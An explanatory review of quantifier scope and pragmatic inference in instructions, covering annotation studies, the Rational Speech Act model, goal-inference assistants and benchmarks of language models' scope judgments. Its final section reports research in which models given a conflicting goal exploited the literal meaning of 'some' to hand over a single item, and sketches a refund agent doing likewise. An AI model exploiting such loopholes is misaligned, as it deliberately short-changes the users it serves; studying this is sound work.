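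For each pair of scope-taking phrases in a sentence, annotators recorded which one had wider scope, or that the order made no difference. In "Replace every line in the file ending in punctuation with a blank line", "the file" has wider scope than "every line", which has wider scope than "a blank line". This means that there is one file and each matching line gets its own blank replacement.

The annotators gave a plural such as "the lines" two labels, one for the group as a whole and one for an unspoken "each". "Print a list of the lines that do not start with a digit" uses both, because the user wants one list for the whole group but the program has to check each line separately. The plural is therefore collective in one part of the instruction and distributive in another. Such cases matter because plurals are far more common than words like "every". In the Penn Treebank, a standard collection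 of grammatically analysed English, plurals make up 20% of nouns, while explicit universal quantifiers make up less than 1% of determiners.

People with a concrete task in view seem to agree on scope fairly well. Three annotators with some training in linguistics labelled the same 100 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, their agreement was 75% for pairs of phrases and 66% for whole sentences. Many disagreements were about whether a pair needed an order. When the researchers counted a pair as a match if either annotator had left it unordered, agreement rose to 92.3% for pairs and 89% for sentences. Agreement was only 52% in an earlier corpus of newspaper sentences by Higgins and Sadock, although its annotators had just two quantifiers per sentence to consider.

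The annotators' labels do not always follow the surface order. In "Find an occurrence of the word 'TBA' in every line", they gave "every line" scope over "an occurrence". A single occurrence cannot be in every line, so the surface reading makes no sense. Anderson's 80% preference for surface scope would be the wrong prior for an agent interpreting this instruction.

Manshadi, Gildea and Allen (2013), in *Plurality, Negation, and Quantification*, trained a program to predict the labels. For each pair of phrases, a classifier estimated the probability of each possible order and of no order. It used features such as the quantifier word, the main noun, whether the noun was plural and how the phrases were related grammatically. A second step combined the pairs into a consistent order for the whole sentence. The program learned from 350 sentences and was then scored on 100 others:

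| Pairs scored | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.784 | 0.720 | 0.751 |
| Pairs with an unspoken "each" | 0.836 | 0.734 | 0.782 |
| Pairs with a negation | 0.733 | 0.550 | 0.629 |

Precision is the share of the program's scope relations that were correct, recall is the share of the annotators' relations that the program found, and the F-score combines the two. An earlier system had an overall F-score of 0.557. The new program labelled every pair correctly in 55% of sentences and found all the annotators' scope relations in 69%.

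The program handled negation worst, which is a problem for requests like "Don't delete all the logs". The whole corpus had only about 120 pairs with a negation, so the program had few examples to learn from. Manshadi and colleagues add that placing a negation correctly usually takes a deeper analysis of meaning than their features allowed.

QuanText records only the reading that annotators preferred for each sentence. It can help an agent find the most likely reading, but it does not give the probability that a user meant something else.

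### Differences between languages and between people

Mandarin Chinese is much stricter about scope than English. Scontras and colleagues compared native speakers of both on sentences where "one" or "a" comes before "every". They concluded that Mandarin does not allow the inverse reading, so the Mandarin version of "A shark ate every pirate" has to be about one shark.

Mandarin speakers can carry this restriction into English. The University of Maryland's *Masha on scope in heritage languages* (2017) summarises a study in which heritage speakers, who grew up with Mandarin at home but became dominant in English, lacked the inverse reading in both languages. *The effect of real-world knowledge on the L2 acquisition of English inverse scope* (2026) tested native Mandarin speakers who had learned English later. These learners accepted an inverse reading when a story left no other plausible interpretation,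 but not when the story allowed both readings.

A Mandarin speaker who writes "A reviewer should check every file" is therefore more likely than other users to want one reviewer for all the files. The room request is less clear because Mandarin normally puts "for every interview" before the verb, which makes a separate room for each interview the surface reading. A user who translates the request into English may reverse the phrases and still mean separate rooms. These studies tested how people understand English, so they are only indirect evidence of what second-language users mean when they write it.

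German speakers accept inverse readings less readily than English speakers do. Mareike Philipp and Malte Zimmermann compared the two languages experimentally in a 2025 paper in *Linguistic Inquiry*. A poster from their project, Philipp's *Cross-linguistic investigations on quantifier scope ambiguities*, reports an online study with 67 German and 43 English speakers. Participants read sentences such as "A fallen tree blocked every access road" and judged whether they could mean that there was only one tree, or more than one. Some theories of German predict that only the one-tree reading is possible. Speakers of both languages preferred that reading, but both also accepted the inverse reading, with more than one tree, English speakers more readily. *Accessing the availability of inverse scope in German in the covered box paradigm* (Fanselow, Zimmermann and Philipp, 2022) used a less direct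 method and also found the inverse reading available to some extent in German.

In Philipp's study, a context that favoured several trees made the inverse reading more acceptable in both languages. This happened even when the quantifier was inside a relative clause, as in "there was a fallen tree that blocked every access road", where standard theories rule out the inverse reading. An agent should therefore be cautious about ruling out a reading on grammatical grounds alone.

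Philipp also found that speakers of the same language differed widely in how they weighed context and grammar, which an average can hide. If users were divided as Anderson's participants were, an agent that always chose the majority reading would misread one request in five. If each person's habits are also stable, many of those mistakes would repeatedly affect the same users.

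## Calculating the intended reading from context

Context can reverse people's usual preference between readings. In a 1973 study by Guy Carden, every participant preferred the "not all" reading of "All the boys didn't arrive, did they?" Every participant also took "All the boys didn't leave until midnight" to mean that none of them left earlier. *Plausibility guides interpretation* (2026) uses these results to argue that listeners favour the reading that is more likely to be true in the situation. An agent can do something similar by treating a request as evidence about the user's goal and estimating how likely a user with each possible goal would be to choose these words.

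### From "some" to "not all"

This approach goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) begins with the apparent gap between logical symbols such as ∃ and everyday words such as "some". The logical "some" is compatible with "all", yet people who hear "some" usually conclude "not all". Grice explained this by the rules, or maxims, that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* groups them into four categories: Quantity (give as much information as the conversation needs and no more), Quality (try to say what is true), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear).

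Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the reasoning for "Alex ate some of the cookies":

1. The speaker said "some", although "all" would have been relevant and more informative.
2. A speaker who knew that Alex ate all the cookies would have said "all".
3. The speaker knows whether Alex ate them all.
4. Therefore, Alex did not eat them all.

Linguists call this conclusion a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger. It doesn't hold if any of the premises is false. For example, a speaker who has seen only half the plate doesn't know whether Alex ate everything, and if the only question is whether Alex has touched the cookies, "all" would be more than the listener needs. Quantity and Quality can also conflict, as when a speaker suspects that Alex ate them all but doesn't have enough evidence to say so.

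"Delete some of the logs" similarly suggests that the agent should leave others alone. The third premise is usually safe to assume here, because users tend to know what they want. But "Stop the release if some of the tests fail" does not mean that the agent should carry on if they all fail. Stopping when some tests fail covers more cases than stopping only when all of them do, so "some" already gives the stronger instruction, and the agent has no reason to ask why the user didn't say "all".

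### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's reasoning gives a yes-or-no answer. The Rational Speech Act model turns it into probabilities by imagining three people. A literal listener knows only what words mean, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice. For an utterance u and a possible meaning m, the equations are:

- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ 1 if u is true of m, and 0 otherwise
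- Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)))
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities on each line must be scaled to add up to 1. P(m) is the prior probability of m. The cost is higher for wordings that take more effort, such as long or rare ones. The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best wording. At α = 0 the choice is random, and when α is large the speaker almost always picks the best one. Degen's literal listener also takes the prior into account, but this makes no difference when all meanings are equally likely beforehand.

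Degen's example has four cookies, so Alex may have eaten any number from zero to four, each with a prior of 20%. The speaker can say "none", "some" or "all", with no penalty for any of them, and α is 1.

1. The literal listener hears "some" and gives 25% to each number from one to four.
2. If Alex ate all four, "all" would lead the literal listener to the truth with probability 1, and "some" with probability 0.25. The speaker therefore says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%.
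3. If Alex ate one, two or three, only "some" is true, so the speaker always says it.
4. The pragmatic listener hears "some" and weighs one, two, three and four cookies in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 0.2. The chance that Alex ate all four is 0.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 6%.

"Some" lowers the probability of "all" from 20% to 6% without ruling it out. With α = 2, the probability would fall to about 2%.

### Adding scope and the question at issue

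*When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments* (Scontras and Pearl, 2021) applies the model to "Every horse didn't jump over the fence". The surface reading is that no horse jumped, and the inverse reading is that not all of them did. Researchers often test this sentence with a story in which one of two horses jumps. A puppet then says the sentence, and the participant judges whether the puppet is right. Adults agree with the puppet 90–100% of the time but five-year-olds only 10–20%, which led some researchers to conclude that children cannot get the inverse reading.

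Later experiments made that explanation doubtful. In one, children accepted the sentence 15% of the time on its own, but 60% of the time when the puppet first said "Every horse jumped over the log, but". In another, the rate rose to 90% when it mattered in the story whether all the attempts succeeded. Children also accepted the sentence 80% of the time after judging unambiguous sentences such as "Not every horse jumped over the fence". Each of these changes could work in several ways at once. The remark about the log, for instance, makes success seem more likely and raises the question of whether every horse succeeded this time too.

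Scontras and Pearl separate these effects by giving the listener three unknowns. These are the number of horses that jumped (w), the scope reading the speaker has in mind (i), and the question the conversation is trying to answer (q). The question may be how many horses jumped, whether all did, or whether none did. The speaker now tries to convey only the answer to q, and the pragmatic listener works out all three together:

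L₁(w, i, q | u) ∝ S₁(u | w, i, q) × P(w) × P(i) × P(q)

The participants had already seen what happened, so a last step models their judgment as a choice between saying the sentence and saying nothing. Scontras and Pearl then changed one prior at a time and left the others neutral. The model predicted these rates of acceptance when one of the two horses had jumped:

| What changes | Least favourable setting | Most favourable setting |
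|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one horse succeeds | 29% (chance of 0.1) | 80% (chance of 0.9) |
| Likeliest question | 38% ("Did none?") | 63% ("Did all?") |
| Prior for the inverse reading | 42% (prior of 0.1) | 57% (prior of 0.9) |

Changing expectations about the horses moves the model's predicted acceptance by 51 percentage points, compared with 25 for changing the question and 15 for changing the scope prior. When the horses are likely to succeed and the question is whether all of them jumped, the model predicts about 91% acceptance, and raising the scope prior from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 0.2 points. The answer is no on either reading, so the speaker has little need to make the scope clear. These figures describe the model's behavior under settings that Scontras and Pearl chose and do not measure how much each factor influences children.

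Adults behave like children when the sentence is "Two horses didn't jump over the fence". When one of two horses jumped, 27.5% of adults accepted the sentence, but 92.5% did after hearing that two horses had jumped over a rock. When two of four horses jumped, which makes the surface reading true, all of them accepted it. The same model can reproduce this pattern, but only if "two" means exactly two and the inverse reading has a low prior. Grammar therefore still affects the model's predictions, although context accounts for most of the change in acceptance.

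*Every ambiguity isn't syntactic in nature* (Chen and van Tiel, 2021) tested the model with measured priors. Its 72 short stories ended in sentences such as "Every case hasn't been solved", which was said by an incompetent detective. One group of 45 people rated how likely each outcome was before the final sentence, a second rated which question mattered, and a third rated the outcomes after reading the sentence. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the third group's ratings. This fell to 0.34 without the measured priors, but only to 0.65 without the question. The question may matter less than Scontras and Pearl's model suggests, or it may work partly through expectations, since people who expected total success also tended to think that the question was whether everything had succeeded.

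A version that always used the inverse reading did best, at 0.70. With this reading, a listener can still conclude that the detective solved nothing, because "not all" is true when none are solved and an incompetent detective makes that outcome likely. Chen and van Tiel concluded that English speakers may always give such sentences the inverse reading and rely on context for the rest.

Real conversation gives weaker support. *Plausibility guides interpretation* found 390 sentences of the "every … not" type in about nine million clauses of American radio and television transcripts. Online participants rated what each speaker meant on a scale from "none" to "not all". Of the individual ratings, 53% fell in the quarter of the scale nearest "not all" and 29% in the quarter nearest "none". Other participants read only the preceding lines and rated how likely the positive version was to be true,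 for example that a random vote counts. Higher expectations went with more "not all" readings, but the effect was small. When expectation rose from 50% to about 73%, the predicted reading moved from 64% to 65% of the way from "none" to "not all".

### Working out "Don't delete all the logs"

The unknown in a request is the user's goal, not a fact about the world. The same equations apply, with m as the goal, the user as the speaker and the agent as the listener. The numbers in the following example are invented.

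Suppose the user has one of two goals: to have the agent delete some logs and keep others ("keep some"), or to have it leave every log alone ("delete none"). The user chooses among three wordings. For "Don't delete all the logs", suppose that the literal listener gives an 80% chance to the surface reading, "not all", and 20% to the inverse reading, "none". Since deleting nothing complies with both readings, the literal listener gives "keep some" only half of the 80%, which is 40%, and "delete none" the remaining 60%. The other two wordings are clear, but one is longer and so has a higher cost:

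| Wording | Cost | L₀ for "keep some" | L₀ for "delete none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't delete all the logs | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Don't delete any logs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete some of the logs and keep the rest | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let α be 2. The probability that each kind of user writes "Don't delete all the logs" is then:

1. For a user who wants to keep some, this wording scores 0.4² = 0.16, and the long one scores e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The user picks "Don't delete all the logs" with probability 0.16 ÷ 0.295, or 54%.
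2. For a user who wants none deleted, it scores 0.6² = 0.36, and "Don't delete any logs" scores 1. The probability is 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or 26%.

A user who wants to keep some files is about twice as likely to use this wording as one who wants nothing deleted, so the wording doubles the odds of "keep some". If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "keep some" rises to about 67%. The literal listener favoured "delete none". The pragmatic listener also considers that a user who wanted nothing deleted could have said so briefly and clearly.

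Context enters through the prior. If the disk is full and the user has just asked for more space, a user who wants no logs deleted is unlikely. If an audit is due next week and the auditors will want the records, that goal becomes much more likely:

| Context | "Keep some" before the request | "Keep some" after the request |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 50% | 67% |
| Full disk | 90% | 95% |
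| Pending audit | 10% | 19% |

The wording favors "keep some" by the same factor in all three cases, but before the audit the context outweighs it. If the disk is full and an audit is also due, the model needs a new prior for that combination, which the equations do not supply. They also do not determine whether 95% is high enough to start deleting, because that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

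### Learning the goal from what the user does

A user's actions are evidence too. Suppose the user copies three of the ten logs to a separate folder before the audit. If a user who wants to keep some is four times as likely to do this as one who wants none deleted, the odds of "keep some" rise fourfold, and its probability rises from 19% to 48%. This calculation assumes that the copying and the choice of words are independent given the user's goal.

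*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models how an observer infers a team's goal from its members' actions and instructions. The model uses GPT-3, a language model, to estimate how likely an instruction is under each possible plan. The full model's estimates of the team's goal correlated with people's at 0.96, and instructions led to faster and more certain conclusions than actions alone.

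The same research group then built CLIPS, an assistant that uses this inference to help. As Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe it, the user has a goal g and makes a plan π for both partners. The user acts on that plan and mentions only a few of its important steps, because long instructions take effort. CLIPS reasons back from what it observes:

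P(g, π | words, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(π | g) × P(words | π) × P(user's actions | π)

In one example from the CLIPS paper, a user puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request gives no number, but the user probably wants three of each, to match the plates. In another example, a player asks for one red key when reaching the gem takes two. CLIPS fetches both because it treats the instruction as a partial summary of the plan. This helps a user who has left something out, but if CLIPS infers the wrong plan, the same reasoning leads it to over-apply the instruction.

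The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because CLIPS could otherwise infer from its own lack of movement that the user didn't need help. A file agent could make the same mistake if it treated the fact that it has deleted nothing so far as evidence that the user wants nothing deleted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with doors and keys and 25 household tasks. They measured the average probability it gave to the user's true goal:

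| Evidence used | Doors and keys | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

People scored 0.67 on the door puzzles. In the household tasks, CLIPS chose all of the help the user needed, but about 13% of what it chose was wrong. A literal listener chose 70% of the needed help, and 36% of its choices were wrong. But the tests were small, with four possible goals in the puzzles and 6 to 12 in the household tasks. Someone has to list the possible goals and plans before CLIPS can run. CLIPS then checks every one, which becomes impractical when there are many.

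Language models can propose goals without such a list. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) describes Tomcat, an agent that infers what a partner wants after seeing a few worked examples of the reasoning. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) report in *CEMIR vs. FISER* that Tomcat matched human participants on a purpose-built test. Their own study used 400 household episodes in which a person does several things and then gives a vague instruction. One method had the model infer the person's goal before planning what to do. The other added a written scene and a generated picture for each action. In 16 comparisons, across four models up to GPT-5 and four levels of difficulty, neither method was significantly better. The results depended mainly on the model and the difficulty of the episode. The hardest level contains requests that nobody can resolve without strong priors about what people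 want.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The result can depend on which wordings the calculation includes. If "Don't delete any logs" is missing from the example above, a user who wants none deleted has no clear alternative to "Don't delete all the logs". The probability of "keep some" then falls from 67% to 35%, which reverses the agent's best guess. If the long wording is missing instead, that probability rises to 79%. Chen and van Tiel had the same difficulty with real data. Like Scontras and Pearl, they first allowed speakers only the ambiguous sentence or silence. When they added sentences with "no" and "every" as alternatives, grammar seemed to matter more. They concluded that researchers first need to find out which alternatives people consider.

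Researchers can also adjust the other numbers until the model fits the data. *Plausibility guides interpretation* based the model's penalty for each wording on how often that type of sentence occurs in speech, and predicted a 70% preference for the inverse reading of "No marble isn't red". People's average preference was between 27% and 47%. Raising α to 1.65 and the prior chance of a red marble to 67% then made the model match people's answers. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) write in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that the framework's predictions consistently prove correct. But a match after such adjustments is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

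A very strong prior can also outweigh the words. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that Alex eats every cookie, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other four amounts. Under the equations above, hearing "Alex ate some of the cookies" lowers this only to 71%. Many people would take the remark as a sign that they had been wrong about Alex. *Summary and outlook*, a chapter of an online textbook on these models, says that researchers can build such doubts into the model. It cites work by Degen and others in which the listener does not assume that the speaker shares the same prior. For an agent, this would mean treating an unexpected request as a reason to check its beliefs about the situation, such as whether the audit is still going ahead.

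Users may also choose their words without much care. The 390 transcript sentences are evidence of this, because each speaker could have said "nothing" or "not everything" instead. Some speakers were repeating the other person's wording. A caller complained to Michael Eisner, then head of Disney, that "everything has moved to California", and Eisner replied, "everything has not moved to California." A user may write "Don't delete all the logs" because the agent has just proposed to delete all the logs. The choice of "all" over "any" is then weaker evidence of the user's goal.

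A lower α can represent carelessness. With α = 1 and equal priors, the probability of "keep some" falls from 67% to 58%. A larger penalty on the other wordings can represent an echo. If the penalty on each rises by one unit and α stays at 2, the probability is 55%. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank describe extensions in which the listener also reasons about how a particular speaker uses words. An agent could use the same idea to learn a user's habits from earlier requests and corrections. For a user who has always written "all" where others would write "any", 35% is the right figure, even though 67% may be right for most people.

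## How well language models judge scope

An agent built on a language model usually writes a plan or some code without running calculations like these, and its output follows one reading of the request or another. How often it follows the right one depends largely on what the model learned in training. Researchers who tested this in 2023 and 2024 came to opposite conclusions.

### Conflicting results in 2023 and 2024

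Walid Saba, whose 2001 model with Corriveau used world knowledge to choose between readings, doubted that language models could do the same. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023), Saba asked a model how many states are meant in "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment". It answered one, but Saba thinks most speakers would mean several. The model also interpreted "A journalist from the BBC is always present in every civil war" as being about a single journalist. It answered that no specific cowboy was meant in "Next week Susan is going to be married to some cowboy from Arizona", although someone marrying next week has presumably chosen a partner. Saba concluded that language models of any size will always fail in such contexts.

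Three failed prompts are weak evidence for a claim about all language models. The first may not be a failure, because one state is the correct answer under É. Kiss and Pafel's rule for phrases with "in".

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested models more systematically, using AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In about a third of the pairs, the answer depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence. In one pair, for example, a statement that many schools have banned a novel is followed by "The novel has not been banned in many schools". The second sentence contradicts the first if it means that few schools have banned the novel, but not if it means that many schools have no ban.

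The researchers asked models to write out the possible interpretations and the answer that goes with each. Human reviewers accepted 32% of the attempts by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, compared with 90% of the interpretations in the dataset. Another test used four true-or-false statements: that a sentence may have a given meaning, does not necessarily have it, cannot have it, or can only have that meaning. GPT-4 got 63% right, where guessing gives 50%. For 76% of the pairs of interpretations, it also gave contradictory answers, marking as true that the sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

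Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, had models translate sentences such as "every cow saw a dog" into logic. The prompt showed how to translate the parts of such a sentence but not a whole one. The researchers checked whether a model's top five outputs included both readings. None of the seven models produced both for any of the 200 "every … a" sentences or the 200 "a … every" sentences. A model's five outputs tended to be variations on one formula. GPT-3.5 almost always gave a correct formula for "every cow saw a dog", the one that allows a different dog for each cow.

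The models did better when the prompt contained ten worked examples, some with one reading and some with the other. Most models then used each reading about as often as the examples did, with an average error of around ten percentage points. An agent's choice of reading may therefore change if its prompt includes a user's earlier corrections. But a model that chooses the shared room in three cases out of ten still gives the user one reading each time, without indicating that there was another.

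Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also asked three people to judge each of 80 ambiguous sentences, 40 of them about scope. People's confidence in a reading varied with the words in the sentence. Codegen-16B, the only model in this comparison, gave nearly the same extreme probability to most scope sentences of the same type. It seemed to favor the same reading for each word order, largely regardless of what the sentence was about.

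### Choosing the reading that people prefer

Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*. They started from the law-school logic puzzles that AnderBois and colleagues had collected. A model read a sentence such as "There are exactly six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table" and chose between two options: the six chairs are all around the same table, or they aren't. They kept only the 153 sentences on which at least 75% of people chose the same option. They used each sentence twice, swapping the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50%.

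A model could also score well by ignoring the sentence and choosing whichever option sounded more likely in general. To check for this, Kamath and colleagues removed the sentence and asked the same question about the options alone:

| | With the sentence | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 91% | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B | 88% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 67% |
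| People | 90% | not tested |

Llama 2 is a family of models from Meta, and 70B and 7B are their sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The 7B model did worse with the sentence than without it, so its score doesn't measure how well it judges scope. GPT-4 got halfway from guessing to a perfect score using the options alone, and seeing the sentence added another 23 percentage points. The 90% for people is how often individuals agreed with the majority. GPT-4 therefore predicted the majority's choice better than the average participant did, which is a useful skill for an agent.

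People preferred the inverse reading of 41 sentences, and GPT-4 chose that reading 99% of the time, so it was not simply following word order. On a set of 837 sentences, GPT-4 scored 96% when it was shown the sentence and 72% when it was not, although it had drafted most of these sentences. These results are strong evidence against Saba's claim that models cannot find the readings people prefer.

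The test includes only sentences that most people interpret the same way, and it presents them without context. "Book a room for every interview" is harder because its cues conflict and the right reading may depend on the calendar.

### Measuring sensitivity to a second reading

A model can choose the preferred reading without showing that it has detected the other one. Kamath and colleagues tested for this with sentences like "Bachi usually meets two professors", which may mean the same two professors every time or any two. Some continuations fit only one reading, such as "He likes those two professors" for the same pair and "It's a different pair each time" for varying pairs.

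The researchers compared each ambiguous sentence with a similar one that has only the first kind of reading. "Bachi met two professors yesterday" would be a suitable control. Let S be the ambiguous sentence, C the control, F₁ the continuation about the same two professors and F₂ the one about different pairs. The ambiguity score α (alpha) is:

α = [ln P(F₁ | C) − ln P(F₂ | C)] − [ln P(F₁ | S) − ln P(F₂ | S)]

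P(F₁ | C) is the probability that the model assigns to F₁ after reading C. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. After the control, suppose F₁ is 20 times as probable as F₂. The first bracket is ln 20, or about 3.0.
2. After the ambiguous sentence, suppose F₁ is only twice as probable. The second bracket is ln 2, or about 0.7.
3. The score is 3.0 − 0.7 = 2.3.

A positive score means the ambiguous sentence makes "a different pair" relatively more likely than the control does, as it should. The control corrects for the possibility that F₁ is more probable than F₂ just because it uses more common words.

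The GPT-3.5 model in the table above had a positive score for all 29 sentences in the original set and for 90% of the 110 in a larger one. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, had positive scores for 52% and 80%. A positive score is easy to get, since the probabilities only have to move in the right direction. The GPT-3.5 model's scores correlated moderately with people's ratings of the same continuations, at 0.62 on the first set and 0.48 on the second. Kamath and colleagues could not test GPT-4, the best model at choosing readings, for sensitivity to a second reading because OpenAI did not release the necessary probabilities.

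### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is that the studies used different sentences. AmbiEnt mostly covers other kinds of ambiguity, and Kamath and colleagues found only about 20 cases of scope ambiguity among its 579 ambiguous examples. To test this, they put a sample of their own scope sentences into AmbiEnt's true-or-false format. GPT-4 scored 64%, almost the same as on the original data.

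A model's score depends heavily on how it is tested. The chat version of Llama 2 70B had a positive ambiguity score for 85% of the sentences in the larger set, but got only 57% of the true-or-false statements right. AmbiEnt's results show a similar gap. In one test, Liu and colleagues checked whether continuations of either interpretation fit the ambiguous sentence better than continuations of a version with one noun changed. Google's FLAN-T5 passed this test for 81% of sentences, compared with 33% for guessing. When the same model had to write out the interpretations, reviewers accepted none of its answers.

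Models thus did well when they chose between concrete situations or assigned probabilities to text, but badly when they had to state what a sentence can mean or translate both readings into logic. Saba also asked models for statements about meaning. Kamath and colleagues suggest that models may capture an ambiguity without being able to describe it reliably.

To ask "Do you want one room or three?", an agent has to put both readings of the request into words. The ambiguity score doesn't help with this, because somebody has to write both continuations before calculating it. GPT-4's results suggest that an agent of that generation would often have picked the more likely reading of a clear-cut sentence, but would have been unreliable at telling its user that there was another reading.

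### English and Chinese

In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) tested whether models, like human speakers, accept inverse readings less readily in Mandarin than in English. They wrote short stories that each fit one reading of a sentence. In the stories for "Every child climbed a tree", the children either each climb a different tree or all climb the same one. They then measured the sentence's surprisal after each story. Surprisal is high when the model gives the sentence a low probability. They counted lower surprisal after the story with different trees as a preference for the surface reading.

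They tested seven models, all small and old by the standards of 2025, in both languages. Two of them show the main patterns:

| Model | Sentence type | English: surface / inverse | Chinese: surface / inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (English) | every … a | 3.1 / 3.4 | 1.4 / 1.6 |
| | a … every | 4.4 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| BERT-large | every … a | 1.4 / 1.7 | 4.0 / 3.4 |
| | a … every | 2.5 / 2.6 | 4.9 / 4.0 |

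Most models favoured the surface reading of "every … a" sentences, as people do. People favour the surface reading even more strongly for "a … every" sentences, but the models with a clear preference favoured the inverse reading. Such a model would tend to read "A reviewer should check every file" as allowing several reviewers, when most people would expect one.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the two BERT models came closest to matching the human difference between the two languages, because their surprisal after the inverse-scope stories was higher in Chinese than in English. But BERT-large's surprisal was higher in Chinese after both kinds of story, and within Chinese it favoured the inverse reading, the opposite of Chinese speakers' preference. Raw surprisal may mostly reflect how well a model predicts Chinese text in general. The gap in surprisal between the two readings is a better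 guide, and for the English Llama this gap is about the same size in both languages.

The study also gives each model a human-similarity score, based on ratings from native speakers and learners of each language. For each item, it compares the distribution of the model's responses, P, with the distribution of people's, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

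M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ M(x)) over all possible responses x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and a lower divergence gives a higher similarity score. The GPT models scored best overall, followed by the Llama models and then the BERT models. However, the English GPT-2 model reversed the human preference for "a … every", so a good score doesn't rule out an important error.

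*Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (2026), the conference version of the study, also reports that models' behaviour changes when they adopt the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker. An agent might therefore interpret a request differently depending on how its prompt describes the user's languages. This would help only if the change matched how such users actually write.

### Database questions with two answers

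Saba argued that translating questions into database queries is a fair test of understanding, because a query with the wrong scope returns the wrong answer. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) is such a test, with 846 small databases and 1,277 ambiguous questions, 501 of them ambiguous in scope. The models had to answer the questions in SQL, the standard language for database queries.

One of the scope questions is the earlier example, "What activities does each gym offer?" Suppose one gym offers yoga and boxing, and the other offers yoga and spinning. The query for one reading returns a list for each gym, and the other query returns only yoga, which both offer. Saparina and Lapata made sure every scope question's database contained a shared item like this, so that the two queries give different results. A program can then score a model by running its queries and comparing the results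 with the correct ones.

The models could see the whole database and had instructions to write a query for each interpretation of an ambiguous question. Of the six models tested, Llama 3 70B captured ambiguity best. On scope questions that people had reworded to leave only one reading, it wrote the right query 90.4% of the time. On the original questions, it wrote 41.5% of the correct queries and gave both for 2.9% of the questions. These figures imply that it wrote exactly one correct query for about 77% of the questions and neither for about 20%. The model could write either kind of query but had difficulty giving both.

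In 83.5% of the cases where Llama 3 70B got at least one query right, it correctly wrote the query that gives a separate list for each gym. That preference may be reasonable, because "each" tends to take wide scope and someone who asks this question probably wants a list for each gym. AMBROSIA treats both readings as equally correct and does not record how likely people find them, so its scores measure whether a model can list the readings but not whether it can choose well between them.

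A worked example in the prompt helped only a little. Across all types of ambiguity in the dataset, it raised the share of questions for which GPT-4o found every query from 0.4% to 4.5%. Larger gains may need training, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses AMBROSIA for that.

### Understanding "some" but giving one

A model may interpret a request correctly and still not do what the user meant. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's request. In one scenario, a model controlling a robotic system must keep as many gold rings as possible, but must hand them over when a user asks. The user then says, "give me some of your gold rings".

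When a user asks for "some" rings, giving one fits the logical meaning of the word but is probably not what the user wants. Llama 3.1 70B gave only one item in about two thirds of trials (318 of 480). Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave one, even from a stock of 10,000. Most of the other models gave more than one, and many gave more when the stock was larger. The price of the items made no clear difference.

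The researchers separately asked the models whether a user who asks for "some" wants one item or more than one. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "more than one" every time, as did nearly all the other models, so misunderstanding the word does not fully explain why they failed to give more. In one trial, Llama wrote in its reasoning that "some" was ambiguous, then settled on the smallest possible amount to keep as many pencils as it could.

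The question about what the user wants left out the instruction to keep as many items as possible. The answers therefore show how the models interpret "some" when no other goal conflicts with it, but not whether they would answer the same way while pursuing a conflicting goal. Choi and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A stronger test would keep the goal in the prompt and ask both what the user wants and what the model will do.

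The same conflict could arise in ordinary work. Suppose a shop tells its agent to keep refunds low, and a customer writes "Please refund some of the damaged plates". The agent would under-apply the request if it refunded only one plate, even if it could explain that the customer meant several.

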